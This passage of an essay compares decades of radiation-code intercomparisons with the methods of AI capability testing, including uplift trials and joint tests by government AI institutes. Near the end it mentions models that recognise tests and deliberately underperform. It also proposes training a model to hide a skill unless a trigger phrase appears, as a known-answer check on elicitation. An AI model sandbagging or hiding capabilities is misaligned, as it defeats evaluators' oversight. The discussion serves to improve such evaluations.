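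SPECTRE covered one place in one season. The US Department of Energy, which had paid for ICRCCM, set up the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement (ARM) program to make similar measurements continuously in different climates. The first site opened in Oklahoma in 1992, and others followed in the tropical Pacific and northern Alaska.

### Radiative closure

A radiative closure study takes measured temperatures, humidities and other properties of the air, calculates the radiation they should produce, and compares the result with radiation measured at the same place and time. Closure means that the two match to within their uncertainties. Mlawer and Turner describe it as a test of three things at once: the radiation instrument, the code and the description of the atmosphere. For small errors, and with humidity $x$ standing in for all the inputs, the gap between measurement and calculation is

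$$F_{\text{obs}} - F_{\text{calc}}(x_{\text{obs}}) \approx \epsilon_{\text{instrument}} - \epsilon_{\text{code}} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\epsilon_x$$

where each $\epsilon$ is an error. A gap does not reveal which term caused it, and a gap of zero may mean only that the terms cancel. ARM's early history includes a case of nearly every kind.

In the first long series of comparisons in Oklahoma, the implied error in the calculated flux in humid air was about 15 watts per square metre, against about 5 in SPECTRE. Ellingson and colleagues suspected thin cloud, aerosol or faulty humidity readings. Others wondered whether the air during SPECTRE had just happened to be clean. The argument ended when the team put a second AERI next to the first and got different readings, because something was blocking a small part of the first instrument's view.

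Spectra measured under very moist air in Papua New Guinea in 1993 differed widely from the calculations between 800 and 1,000 cm⁻¹, which implied that the code's continuum was too weak in that range. A research cruise in the western Pacific confirmed this in 1996 with a newer AERI, and the modellers strengthened the continuum. Humidity measurements limited further progress, but their uncertainty in Oklahoma fell from about 15% in the early 1990s to 3% a decade later. With the better data, Turner, Tobin and colleagues (2004), in *The QME AERI LBLRTM*, found the continuum 3 to 8% too strong over much the same range. After they corrected it, calculated and measured clear-sky fluxes at the ground differed by less than 1.5 watts per square metre across a wide range of conditions.

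Modellers seeking closure can also make the wrong repair. In 2002 they used spectra from Alaska and from aircraft to adjust the shape of carbon dioxide's absorption lines and its weak continuum. They later added line coupling, the effect of neighbouring lines on one another, and spectra from the tropical Pacific showed that the earlier adjustments were no longer needed. Those adjustments had improved the match by compensating for missing physics. Measurements in a second climate helped to expose this, much as running a second atmospheric profile exposed compensating errors in ICRCCM.

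In the best-known dispute, Seiji Kato and his collaborators found in 1997 that calculated sunlight at the ground exceeded the measured amount by about 5% on several clear days. They ruled out many explanations and speculated that the codes lacked an unknown absorber, "gas X". Other groups found similar gaps. These comparisons used total flux, but a gas absorbs at particular frequencies, so spectra could test the idea. Spectra from two instruments, which together covered the visible and near infrared, revealed some missing oxygen absorption, worth less than 1 watt per square metre, and no trace of gas X. Mlawer and Turner report that the method would have detected an absorber weaker than the proposed one. The main cause turned out to be poor calibration of the instruments that measured total flux, so adding gas X to the codes to match those measurements would have been a mistake.

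A measurement tests only the part of a calculation to which it is sensitive. Nearly 40% of the heat that the Earth emits to space is in the far infrared, but this range is usually invisible from the ground because water vapour makes the air opaque. To find air dry enough, ARM had to use an icebreaker in the Arctic winter, run a further campaign in Alaska and work at a site 5.3 kilometres up in the Chilean Andes. Even after the first Arctic correction, the new data changed the air-pressure part of the continuum by nearly 50% at 200 cm⁻¹, and the change noticeably altered a climate model's simulation.

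### Seven cases from real days

By 2003, scientists close to ARM thought its measurements were mature enough to support a new intercomparison. This became the Continual Intercomparison of Radiation Codes (CIRC), which opened in June 2008. Lazaros Oreopoulos of NASA led it with Eli Mlawer of Atmospheric and Environmental Research, a Massachusetts company. In ICRCCM, nobody had checked the reference results for the test cases against the real atmosphere. *The Continual Intercomparison of Radiation Codes (CIRC)* (Oreopoulos and Mlawer, 2009) called this a major deficiency. Oreopoulos and Mlawer built CIRC's cases from days when ARM had measured both the air and the radiation.

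To qualify, a day had to show closure for both sunlight and heat radiation, at the ground and at the top of the atmosphere. The clear days had to span a range of humidity, aerosol and sun angle. On the cloudy days, a uniform layer of liquid cloud had to cover the whole sky. The organisers left out ice clouds because the effective size of ice crystals does not determine how they scatter light. The six measured cases were three clear days in Oklahoma, one clear day in Alaska, a thick cloud in Oklahoma and a thin one at Point Reyes in California. The seventh case was the Alaskan day with carbon dioxide doubled from 375 to 750 parts per million, which could not be measured.

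Subtracting the calculated fluxes that Oreopoulos and Mlawer published from the observed ones gives the following differences, in watts per square metre.

| Case | Heat radiation, ground | Heat radiation, top | Sunlight, ground | Sunlight, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, clear, September 2000 | +1.5 | −2.6 | +4.7 | −5.2 |
| Oklahoma, clear and humid, July 2000 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −2.6 | +10.7 |
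| Oklahoma, clear, May 2000 | +3.4 | −3.2 | −0.6 | −14.0 |
| Alaska, clear, May 2004 | +2.3 | −1.4 | −3.9 | +2.9 |
| Oklahoma, thick cloud, March 2000 | +3.8 | −7.0 | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| California, thin cloud, July 2005 | +0.6 | +3.8 | +6.1 | −0.4 |

The gaps in the first column are the most reassuring, at 1.2% or less. But all six have the same sign, which would happen only about once in 32 times if the errors were random and independent, so a small systematic error probably remains in the instruments, the inputs or the code. For the humid July day, the AERI spectrum matched the calculation to the equivalent of less than 1 watt per square metre, so most of that day's gap of 2.5 probably comes from the flux instrument or from frequencies the AERI doesn't cover.

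The last column gives much weaker support. On two of the clear days, the measured reflected sunlight differed from the calculation by more than 8%. The organisers had inferred the measured values from a weather satellite that records only a few narrow bands from one angle, so they may well be less accurate than the calculation. Even so, the measurements could not settle a disagreement of a few watts between two codes about reflected sunlight.

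Closure was the main condition for including a day, so the good match between reference and measurement is partly a result of the selection. The match supports the reference results for these seven cases, which is what a benchmark needs, but it does not show how often the line-by-line model would match measurements from a day picked at random. The ARM comparisons over many days are better evidence of that.

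### How the codes did

Eleven longwave and 13 shortwave codes took part. After the exercise began, participants asked for simpler cases to help them find the causes of errors, so the organisers added versions that left out the cloud, the aerosol or the variation of surface reflectivity with wavelength. This brought the total to nine longwave and 23 shortwave cases. The simplified versions no longer corresponded to anything measured, so although CIRC had started from real days, it also needed some artificial cases like those that had made ICRCCM so informative.

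*The Continual Intercomparison of Radiation Codes* (Oreopoulos, Mlawer and colleagues, 2011) found the longwave codes fairly accurate. Every longwave code came within 3% of the reference result for the flux leaving the top of the atmosphere in every case, and only one missed by more than 3% for the flux at the ground, in the two Alaskan cases. Averaged over all cases and fluxes, errors stayed below 2% for every longwave code and below 7% for every shortwave code. The shortwave average left out diffuse sunlight (the part that arrives after scattering), which the codes handled worst.

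Some of the longwave success came from errors that cancelled. In about 70% of the combinations of code and case, the net heat loss of the whole atmosphere had a smaller percentage error than the flux at either boundary. One code calculated about 1.5% too much radiation reaching the ground and about 2% too little escaping to space. On the September day in Oklahoma, those errors would be roughly 4 and 6 watts per square metre, so the total heat loss would be off by only 2. The atmosphere as a whole would cool at nearly the right rate, but the ground would receive too much heat. Within the atmosphere, the typical error in the clear-sky cooling rate exceeded 0.25 degrees a day for some codes.

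Several of the shortwave faults were old. Most of the fast codes, especially those with few spectral intervals, underestimated how much sunlight the air absorbs, as in ICRCCM. In the cases without cloud or aerosol, only two codes, one of them a line-by-line model, calculated the absorption to within 2.5% every time. Codes also differed in how they averaged the ground's reflectivity over wide spectral bands, which changed their results for sunlight reflected to space.

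The codes were particularly poor at calculating the effect of carbon dioxide on sunlight, and some left it out altogether. In one code, doubling carbon dioxide changed the flux at frequencies where the gas does not absorb, apparently because the code also increased oxygen, methane and other gases. For heat radiation, most codes were within 0.5 watts per square metre of the reference result for doubled carbon dioxide. Oreopoulos and colleagues noted that other researchers had scrutinised this quantity more closely, which may explain the better agreement.

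The reference model ignored the scattering of heat radiation by clouds, which at least three participating codes could include. A code that adds correct physics can look less accurate when scored against such a reference, so the organisers accepted results with and without scattering.

The participants were also less independent than their number suggests. Five of the longwave codes kept their errors at both boundaries within 1%, but three of them were closely related: the fast code RRTM, its quicker version RRTMG, and a copy of RRTMG in a Finnish group's climate model. Mlawer's company had written RRTM, RRTMG and the line-by-line model that supplied the reference results, and it had taken RRTM's absorption data from that model. The three codes' accuracy shows that they reproduce the line-by-line model well, and closure with ARM's measurements supports the line-by-line model itself. But a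 spectroscopic error in that model would also appear in the codes derived from it, and the shared error would count as agreement in CIRC's comparison.

The organisers planned to continue CIRC with new phases on ice clouds and extreme humidity. *The Continual Intercomparison of Radiation Codes (CIRC)*, a presentation by Mlawer and Oreopoulos to climate modellers, reported that the funding had expired and that they were running the project as volunteers. The most laborious tasks were finding days with closure at every boundary and running and validating the reference model.

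### Whether the codes converged

By 2006 the Radiative Transfer Model Intercomparison Project, led by William Collins, had compared line-by-line reference models with the codes of most of the climate models in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment. It compared their calculations of the change in flux from added greenhouse gases. The line-by-line models had come to agree very well with one another, but in many cases the climate-model codes showed "substantial discrepancies" from them, 15 years after ICRCCM had reported the same thing. Some of the codes omitted the absorption of sunlight by methane and nitrous oxide.

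In 2015 Robert Pincus and colleagues repeated the exercise for clear skies in *Radiative flux and forcing parameterization error in aerosol-free clear skies*. The reference models typically agreed to within 1 watt per square metre. The codes in use were roughly half as accurate for heat radiation and worse for sunlight, where most still underestimated absorption. Recent revisions had reduced the error in most cases. A code's error for today's atmosphere was essentially unrelated to its error for the effect of quadrupling carbon dioxide. Measurements can directly check only the error for today's atmosphere, so a code that matches observations may still misjudge the change that climate scientists care about. Confidence in the change has to come from the line-by-line models, whose physics observers have tested over a wide range of temperatures and humidities.

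The Radiative Forcing Model Intercomparison Project later extended the comparison to the global scale. Its organisers chose 100 atmospheric profiles whose weighted average reproduces the global average effect of greenhouse gases since preindustrial times. *Benchmark Calculations of Radiative Forcing by Greenhouse Gases* (Pincus and colleagues, 2020) reported that six line-by-line models agreed on this effect to within 0.025 watts per square metre. Even recently developed fast codes typically had errors at least four times as large. The line-by-line models agreed less well for sunlight, because they treated the water-vapour continuum differently.

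In *Reducing uncertainties in climate models*, a 2018 article in *Science*, Brian Soden, William Collins and Daniel Feldman argued from this record that modellers could remove much of the spread in climate models' estimates of carbon dioxide's radiative effect by using better radiation codes. The models had continued to disagree for decades, although the physics was well known and accurate calculations were available. Some of the spread has other causes, since climate models also differ in their clouds, humidity and temperatures, each of which alters the effect of added carbon dioxide. But the codes' share is the part that an intercomparison can identify and a modelling centre can fix without new science.

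The codes in use have improved, though the improvement is hard to quantify. *Contributions of the ARM Program to Radiative Transfer Modeling*, by Mlawer, Iacono and colleagues, describes a simple comparison in which the CIRC codes did better than those of the ICRCCM era. However, CIRC had fewer participants and no single-gas atmospheres, which had produced some of the largest disagreements in ICRCCM.

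The codes converged partly because many modelling centres, after intercomparisons kept finding errors in their own codes, adopted RRTMG instead of fixing them. Its users came to include the main American and European weather centres, the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and the Chinese weather service. Mlawer and colleagues see no harm in this, because the uncertainty in clear-sky radiation is small and climate models can represent other uncertainties by differing elsewhere. That is reasonable as long as someone keeps testing the shared code against spectra.

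RRTM's developers also had to decide how accurate the code needed to be. They aimed for errors of at most 1 watt per square metre in net flux and 0.1 degrees a day in the heating rate of the lower atmosphere. Mlawer and colleagues call these targets ad hoc and know of no study showing that errors of that size would leave a climate simulation unaffected. The first tests used six standard atmospheres, which proved too few to represent conditions around the globe, and later tests used 42.

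Agreement is much worse in cloudy skies. In 2003 Howard Barker and colleagues published a follow-up to ICRCCM that tested sunlight codes on irregular clouds. Many of the codes used the same simplified rule for how cloud layers overlap. The organisers calculated the right answer for the real arrangement of the clouds, and also a "conditional benchmark", the right answer if the clouds had followed the rule. Having both answers let them separate codes with a poor assumption from codes that failed to carry out their own assumption correctly. The second problem was common, as codes that supposedly applied the same rule gave different answers and many missed the conditional benchmark.

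### Trials with people as the measurement

An uplift trial, which is a controlled comparison of people working with and without a model's help, is the closest thing in AI to a field measurement. A written test of a model's biological knowledge supports only a prediction that the model would help a novice. An uplift trial can check that prediction, much as spectrometer measurements can be used to check a calculated flux.

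Many uplift trials do not have participants carry out the real task. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions using the internet, and half of them also used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the model raised the average score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The trial scored only written answers, so it could not show whether anyone would have succeeded at the laboratory work.

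The research organisation Active Site ran a trial that did include laboratory work, with support from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills of concern. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

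Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, and it fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

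Models of that period scored well on written biology tests, so the trial revealed a gap between test scores and outcomes. As in a closure study, the gap alone does not identify the cause. The tests may measure knowledge when the obstacle is manual skill. The novices may have asked poor questions, in which case better training in using the models would have changed the result. The trial may also have been too small. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, then by a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling requires about 320 people per group, roughly four times the size of the trial's groups.

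Such trials are expensive, so each one can cover only a single set of tasks, one level of prior skill and the models available at the time. The tasks also have to be harmless substitutes, so inferring the actual threat from the results remains a matter of judgement. CIRC also had few measurements, with only six cases after years of preparation, but a well-tested physical theory connected those cases to others. No comparable theory predicts how a result for novices would change for trained biologists. CIRC's measurements also stay useful for longer. A spectrum recorded in Oklahoma in 2000 can still test a radiation code written today, whereas AI companies had already released newer models than the ones in the laboratory trial by the time it appeared.

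Uplift trials could still help to calibrate the cheaper tests. If researchers ran the same trial with several models whose test scores differed widely, they could see whether models with higher scores help people more, and perhaps at what score the help becomes substantial. A single trial gives only one data point, and the OpenAI and Active Site trials can't be combined to give two because they used different tasks, kinds of participants and measures of success.

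## Comparisons with no measured answer

CIRC's organisers spent years assembling six measured cases, and they accepted a cloudy day only if a uniform layer covered the whole sky. Nobody can assemble such cases for broken cloud or forests, because that would require recording the position of every droplet or leaf. The equations also have no exact solution for shapes this irregular. Groups that compare codes for these scenes have therefore built their reference results from the codes' outputs. AI evaluators are usually in the same position, because they have no independent record of how much a model could help an attacker, only the scores that different evaluators obtain.

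### Clouds in three dimensions

The codes in most climate models treat the atmosphere as a stack of flat layers. Real clouds have sides that sunlight can enter, and light leaks sideways from the thick parts of a cloud to the thin ones. A 3D code follows this sideways movement but takes much more computation. *The I3RC* (Cahalan, Oreopoulos and colleagues, 2005) describes how members of 18 research groups met in November 1999 to compare such codes in the first phase of the Intercomparison of 3D Radiation Codes (I3RC).

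Most of the codes used the Monte Carlo method, which follows simulated photons through the cloud. Random numbers determine how far each photon travels before it hits a droplet, whether it is absorbed there and, if not, which way it goes next. The cloud's reflectance is the fraction of photons that leave through the top. If the true reflectance is $R$ and the code follows $N$ photons, the typical random error is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/N}$, or about 0.0005 for a reflectance of 0.3 and a million photons. Following more photons reduces this error but can't correct a wrong scattering rule. The main alternative, the Spherical Harmonic Discrete Ordinate Method (SHDOM), solves the equations of radiation on a grid without random numbers.

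The first phase used three clouds. The simplest was half a kilometre wide and had 32 columns, 16 with an optical depth of 2 and 16 with an optical depth of 18, so its main feature was a sudden jump in optical depth. The second came from cloud radar data, and the third from a satellite image of 128 by 128 pixels. The organisers left out gases and aerosol and used a single wavelength, so that any disagreement had to come from how the codes handled clouds. Participants ran the cases at their own institutions without seeing one another's results.

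The organisers chose one of the participating codes as the reference, largely because it was their own. They could use it for trial runs before releasing the cases, and it supplied every output they had asked for. They did not present its results as the truth. Cahalan and colleagues wrote that the aim was to understand the spread of results rather than to find the best code.

Eighteen codes completed one version of the simplest case. Sixteen gave almost indistinguishable results, and the other two differed because they used approximations to save computing time. For the satellite cloud, only two codes gave an average reflectance that differed from the mean of all the codes by about 0.01, or 3.5%. But these results include a second round of submissions. After the 1999 meeting, several participants checked whether they had misread the instructions and reran their codes, so the figures probably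 overstate how well the first attempts agreed.

A code can also match the others on average and still be wrong in detail. The organisers ran a flat-layer calculation on each column of the satellite cloud, with no light passing between columns. The average reflectance was very close to that of the 3D codes, but the reflectance varied too little from place to place because the calculation could not represent the sunlit sides of the cloud. The organisers would have missed this error if they had collected only averages.

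The second phase used two clouds from detailed weather simulations and added gases, aerosol and heating rates. This time the reference result was the consensus mean, the average of the participating codes. Of the thirteen codes that took part, twelve completed one case with cloud alone, but only eight could handle the same cloud with gases and aerosol around it.

The 13 codes generally agreed very well, but 12 of them used Monte Carlo, all except SHDOM. A mistake common to the Monte Carlo codes would have moved the consensus mean almost all the way to the wrong answer, and SHDOM would have looked like the outlier. Where SHDOM matched the other codes, that match is therefore better evidence of accuracy than the agreement among the other 12. Cahalan and colleagues listed the diversity of methods among the project's remaining challenges.

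I3RC also produced a shared open-source Monte Carlo code. A working group led by Robert Pincus wrote it in separate modules so that users could replace one part at a time. The group tested it on all the first-phase cases. The initial version calculated only the average reflected and transmitted flux at one wavelength, with an estimate of the uncertainty. A public code gives newcomers something to check their own work against, but it also reduces independence, because groups that build on the same modules will share any mistake in them.

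### Testing a code against its own assumptions

Howard Barker's 2003 cloud study, which introduced the conditional benchmarks described earlier, had an advantage over I3RC. All the codes on trial used flat-layer approximations, so detailed 3D calculations could supply the reference. The study asked whether each code treated clouds as its author intended, whether the codes agreed with one another, and whether they matched the 3D results. In symbols, the conditional benchmark splits a code's error into two parts:

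$$F_{\text{code}} - F_{\text{3D}} = (F_{\text{code}} - F_{\text{conditional}}) + (F_{\text{conditional}} - F_{\text{3D}})$$

The first bracket is the error in carrying out the assumption, and the second is the error in the assumption itself. Suppose two layers of cloud each cover half the sky. If the layers line up, half the sky is cloudy, but if their positions are unrelated, three-quarters of it is. A code whose author assumes unrelated positions should give the flux for 75% cover. If it doesn't, the code has a bug. If it does, but the real clouds line up, the author needs a better assumption. Two codes with the same assumption could agree perfectly and both give the wrong flux for the real clouds.

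AI evaluators could divide their disagreements in the same way. An evaluator might intend to give a model ten attempts, a working web browser and 100 million tokens. The run records will show whether the model got them, but evaluators must also judge whether that procedure fairly imitates a determined attacker, which they can't determine by rerunning the test.

### How six canopy codes became the reference

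The Radiation Transfer Model Intercomparison (RAMI) began in 1999. It tests codes that calculate how vegetation reflects, absorbs and transmits sunlight. Researchers use these codes to interpret satellite images. The first three phases used simplified plant scenes. Each new phase repeated earlier cases and added others, which gave participants several chances to find their mistakes. By the end of the third phase, six 3D Monte Carlo codes agreed with one another to within 1%. The organisers judged these codes credible and used their results as a "surrogate truth".

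*The RAMI On-line Model Checker (ROMC)* describes a website that uses the six codes' results as a reference. A developer runs a code on a canopy case, submits the output and receives a comparison with the stored reference. If the developer has not seen the reference, a match is a successful prediction rather than a fit. The website also lets developers test a code at any time, instead of waiting about three years for the next phase. A match becomes weaker evidence with repeated submissions, because a developer who learns the size of each miss can adjust the code until it passes. The same risk applies to AI test items that organisers withhold from developers.

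The fourth phase introduced realistic plants. *The fourth phase of the radiative transfer model intercomparison (RAMI) exercise* (Widlowski, Mio and colleagues, 2015) describes six scenes based on field surveys of forests and plantations in Europe and South Africa. Representing one pine stand of about a hectare required almost 900 million geometric shapes. Twelve codes took part, though typically only six or seven calculated a given reflectance. The codes disagreed far more than they had on the simplified scenes, and their answers usually formed no clear cluster. Widlowski and colleagues suspected that much of the spread came from mistakes by the people who set up and ran the codes.

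The team chose not to judge the codes against measurements from the real forests. No survey can record every leaf, so the team had filled many gaps in the scenes with estimates, and a mismatch with the measurements could have come from the scene rather than the code.

They did include one artificial case with a known answer. In it, the soil and bark reflected all light, and the leaves reflected half and transmitted half, so nothing absorbed any. All the incoming light must eventually leave such a canopy, so its albedo (the fraction of sunlight it reflects in all directions) must be exactly 1. The table shows how far the codes' answers fell short on average.

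| Code | Average shortfall in albedo |
|---|---|
| Rayspread | 0.000 |
| CanSPART | 0.000 |
| FLiES | 0.062 |
| FRT | 0.073 |
| pbrt | 0.157 |
| DART | 0.216 |
| RGM | 0.296 |

The mean of these seven answers is about 0.885 and the median about 0.927. The codes did not all run the same scenes, so these averages are only roughly comparable. Both are too low because the five codes that were wrong all erred in the same direction. This is probably because a code can easily lose track of light but rarely creates it. Taking a consensus works best when errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel. Here only two codes were right, and the organisers could identify them only because conservation of energy determined the correct answer.

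### Scoring codes with ISO 13528

Laboratories that measure the same blood sample or metal alloy often take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser scores each laboratory's result. RAMI first applied ISO 13528, an international standard for the statistics of these tests, in its fourth phase. *RAMI-V* (Lanconelli, Gobron and Robustelli, 2023), a presentation to participants in the next phase, outlines the procedure. The organisers ensure that everyone works on the same sample, assign a reference value and set a tolerance. The slide's only entry for that first step is "Participants do their best", because each team must convert the description of the scene into a form its own code can read.

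Lanconelli, Gobron and colleagues (2025), in *The Fifth Phase of the Radiation Transfer Model Intercomparison Exercise (RAMI-V)*, give the scoring formula, which follows the earlier phases:

$$z' = \frac{x - X^*}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}^2 + u_{X^*}^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the code's result, $X^*$ the reference value, $\hat{\sigma}$ the tolerance expressed as a standard deviation, and $u_{X^*}$ the uncertainty of the reference value. For reflectance in a particular direction, the organisers set $\hat{\sigma}$ to 3% of the reference. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score with a magnitude between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a larger magnitude means the participant should act.

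Suppose that the reference reflectance is 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.005, and a code gives 0.43. The tolerance is 3% of 0.40, or 0.012, so

$$z' = \frac{0.43 - 0.40}{\sqrt{0.012^2 + 0.005^2}} = \frac{0.03}{0.013} \approx 2.3$$

and the code gets a warning. If the reference codes had agreed less well and the uncertainty were 0.016, the denominator would be 0.020 and the score 1.5. The same answer would then pass, only because the reference was worse. A proficiency score therefore means little unless the organisers also publish the uncertainty of the reference and keep it small.

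Widlowski and colleagues combined two rules of thumb from metrology and concluded that the tolerance should be at least 20 times the standard uncertainty of the reference. They wanted to judge the codes to within 5%, about the accuracy with which engineers can calibrate satellite instruments, so they needed a reference with a standard uncertainty of at most 0.25%. Their first choice was the standard's robust mean, an average of all the codes that limits the influence of extreme values. But for the realistic scenes, the standard deviation of the codes' reflectances averaged about 17% in one of the main viewing planes. A mean of seven such results would have an uncertainty of about 8%, roughly 30 times the limit.

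For one scene, a citrus orchard in South Africa, they used a single code, Rayspread, as the reference instead. Rayspread had been one of the six credible codes, and it matched exact solutions for light scattered only once to within a fraction of 1%. It also agreed closely with pbrt, a code extensively validated against measurements from that orchard. Of the codes judged against Rayspread, only pbrt met the 5% target. It was almost certain to, because its agreement with Rayspread was one of the reasons they chose Rayspread as the reference. The orchard was the only realistic scene that pbrt ran, and pbrt did not perform well on every output there. The albedo it calculated for the no-absorption case was 0.157 too low.

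### Rival groups of codes

The fifth phase ran eight realistic scenes, six of them from the previous phase. To build a reference, Lanconelli and colleagues looked for codes whose results agreed to within about 2% and averaged those results. For reflectance in four of the scenes, the codes DART, LESS and Raytran qualified. The 2023 presentation had expressed doubt that the realistic scenes could yield a reference, because only two or three codes agreed on each scene, and not always the same ones.

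In the summer pine forest, LESS and Raytran agreed to within 2% on how much light the canopy absorbed, and DART and SPARTACUS agreed to within 2% on a different answer. The winter pine forest had three such pairs. Nobody could tell from the statistics which pair was right. Lanconelli and colleagues chose LESS and Raytran as the reference for absorption because the two codes agreed in seven of the eight scenes, and noted that DART and WPS would be a valid alternative in six. Agreement across many scenes is some evidence that two codes do not match by chance, but they could still be making the same mistake in every scene.

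The choice of reference can change whether a code passes. On albedo, DIRSIG5 was acceptable in 59% of cases when LESS and Raytran formed the reference, and in 78% when DART and WPS did. Part of the difference may come from a different mix of cases, since WPS calculated only one of the two kinds of albedo. For the other outputs, the organisers compared their hand-picked references with a robust mean that left out the code being scored, and the results hardly differed. This suggests that the method of averaging mattered little, but both references came from the same group of codes.

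Lanconelli and colleagues also used an outlier rule that flagged any result too many standard deviations from the mean. With only three to ten results per case, a few bad answers could widen the standard deviation so much that the rule flagged none of them. This happened with albedo under diffuse light. In some scenes the spread was as large as the albedo itself, yet the rule accepted every result.

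### When agreement is evidence

The limits of consensus follow from a simple description of each participant's result:

$$x_i = T + s + d_i$$

Participant $i$'s result can be written as $T + s + d_i$, where $T$ is the true value, $s$ is an error that all participants share, and $d_i$ is the participant's own error. Averaging many results reduces the effect of the individual errors but not of $s$. The results differ only because of $d_i$, so their spread gives no information about $s$. If participants adopt the same data or software, their individual errors may shrink while the shared error grows, and their closer agreement will then look like an improvement.

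One scene in RAMI's fifth phase was a reconstruction of Wytham Woods, a forest in England. A mistake in its files gave it about twice the correct leaf area, 7.6 square metres of leaf per square metre of ground instead of 3.8. The original reconstruction was fixed only after submissions had closed, and the organisers kept the faulty version as a valid scene. All four codes that calculated how much light this canopy absorbs agreed to within 2%. Their results may well have been correct for the scene as supplied, but comparing them could not have revealed that the leaf area was wrong. The shared water-vapour formula in ICRCCM's line-by-line models went unnoticed in the same way, as would a faulty grader or a leaked answer in a common set of AI test items.

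Organisers can introduce a shared error when they also supply the reference. In I3RC's first phase and in the last two phases of RAMI, organisers also ran a code that served as all or part of a reference. This is convenient because they understand the instructions and are willing to run every case. But if an instruction is ambiguous, they will run their code according to their own reading, and a participant who reads it differently will look wrong. An AI company or institute that wrote the test items and also supplied the reference score would have the same advantage.

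Feedback between rounds creates another difficulty because it directs attention to results far from the mean. In the fifth phase, the organisers told participants which of their own results were outliers, without showing them other participants' results. Raytran's team used this feedback to find and fix an error that had made its canopy absorb too much light. Such feedback improves the codes, but a team gets no warning if its code has a mistake that happens to put it near the mean. Some of the final agreement therefore comes from the review, so organisers should publish the first-round results as well as the revised ones.

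Agreement is the strongest evidence when the methods would fail in different ways. A bug in a program that follows random photons is unlikely to produce the same wrong number as a coarse grid in SHDOM, so a match between them makes both errors less likely. To be independent in this way, each team of AI evaluators would have to write its own prompts, build its own harness, design its own grading, and record its scores before seeing anyone else's. If every team uses the same AI model as a grader, their scores will share its errors. If the developer gives every team the same harness and the same advice on elicitation, their agreement will show that the score is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

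The teams would need shared test items to compare their procedures. They would also need some items that each team had written separately for the same skill, because a fault in a shared item could affect every team's results. Even then, the teams could not be fully independent, because they would all be testing the same model, probably through access that its developer controls. If the model recognises tests and performs below its ability, every team may record the same low score.

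Consensus scoring also has a problem specific to capability tests, where weak elicitation lowers scores much as lost light lowered the albedos. Suppose five teams get a success rate of about 20% and a sixth gets 45%. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points and a well-agreed reference of 20%, the sixth team's $z'$ would be about 8, and ISO 13528 would require it to look for its mistake, even if its successes were genuine. The standard is better suited to checks where errors can go either way, such as whether different graders give the same marks to the same answers.

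The surest way to expose a shared error is to include cases with known answers. IAMAS (2012), the international association for meteorology and atmospheric sciences, reported that RAMI had joined a project to compare its credible codes with laboratory measurements of manufactured targets, at national laboratories in Britain, Italy and Finland. The shape of a manufactured target is known, unlike that of a forest. AI evaluators could create a similar test by training a model to have a particular skill but hide it unless a prompt contains a certain phrase. Because the organisers would know that the skill was there, any team that failed to find it would learn that its elicitation was too weak. Success would be less conclusive, because a skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to bring out than one acquired in ordinary training.

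## Joint testing exercises by government AI institutes

In November 2024, government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

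By then the members had completed three joint testing exercises. In the first, three institutes separately tested the same model and compared their scores, much as the radiation groups compared fluxes. In the other two, they mostly divided the work among themselves.

### Three measurements of one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran the first exercise as a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer, Meta, had released the weights (the numbers that define a trained model), so every team could run it. They used two AI testing packages, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore.

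All three ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The American institute also ran MMMLU, a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did best in English. The members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but they wanted to practise testing together.

The SQuAD2.0 scores below are F1 scores, which penalise an answer both for leaving out correct words and for adding wrong ones.

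| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. After sharing their code and reading the run records, the teams traced the gap to differences in their limits on the length of the model's reasoning and in their parsers, the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 once they had aligned both. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the margins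 in the table are standard errors, this gap is about twice its standard error, so a small difference in procedure may have remained.

On SQuAD2.0, by contrast, the teams had deliberately used different prompts to see how much the choice mattered, and their scores differed by more than 9 points. The two gaps correspond to the two kinds of error in Howard Barker's cloud study. Singapore's first GSM8K score was partly due to an execution error, which the team could fix, while the British SQuAD2.0 score was a correct result of a weaker procedure.

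Weak elicitation only lowers a score, so the American result is the best estimate of what the model can do. But the American team had spent extra time improving its prompt for SQuAD2.0. If it did this with the same questions it used for the final score, part of its lead may not carry over to new questions.

The pilot used easy public tests and a single model, but it gave a participant reason to check its own code, as an intercomparison should. Singapore's score of 89.9 was plausible on its own, and Singapore would have had little reason to inspect its parser without two higher scores for comparison.

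### Sharing out the work

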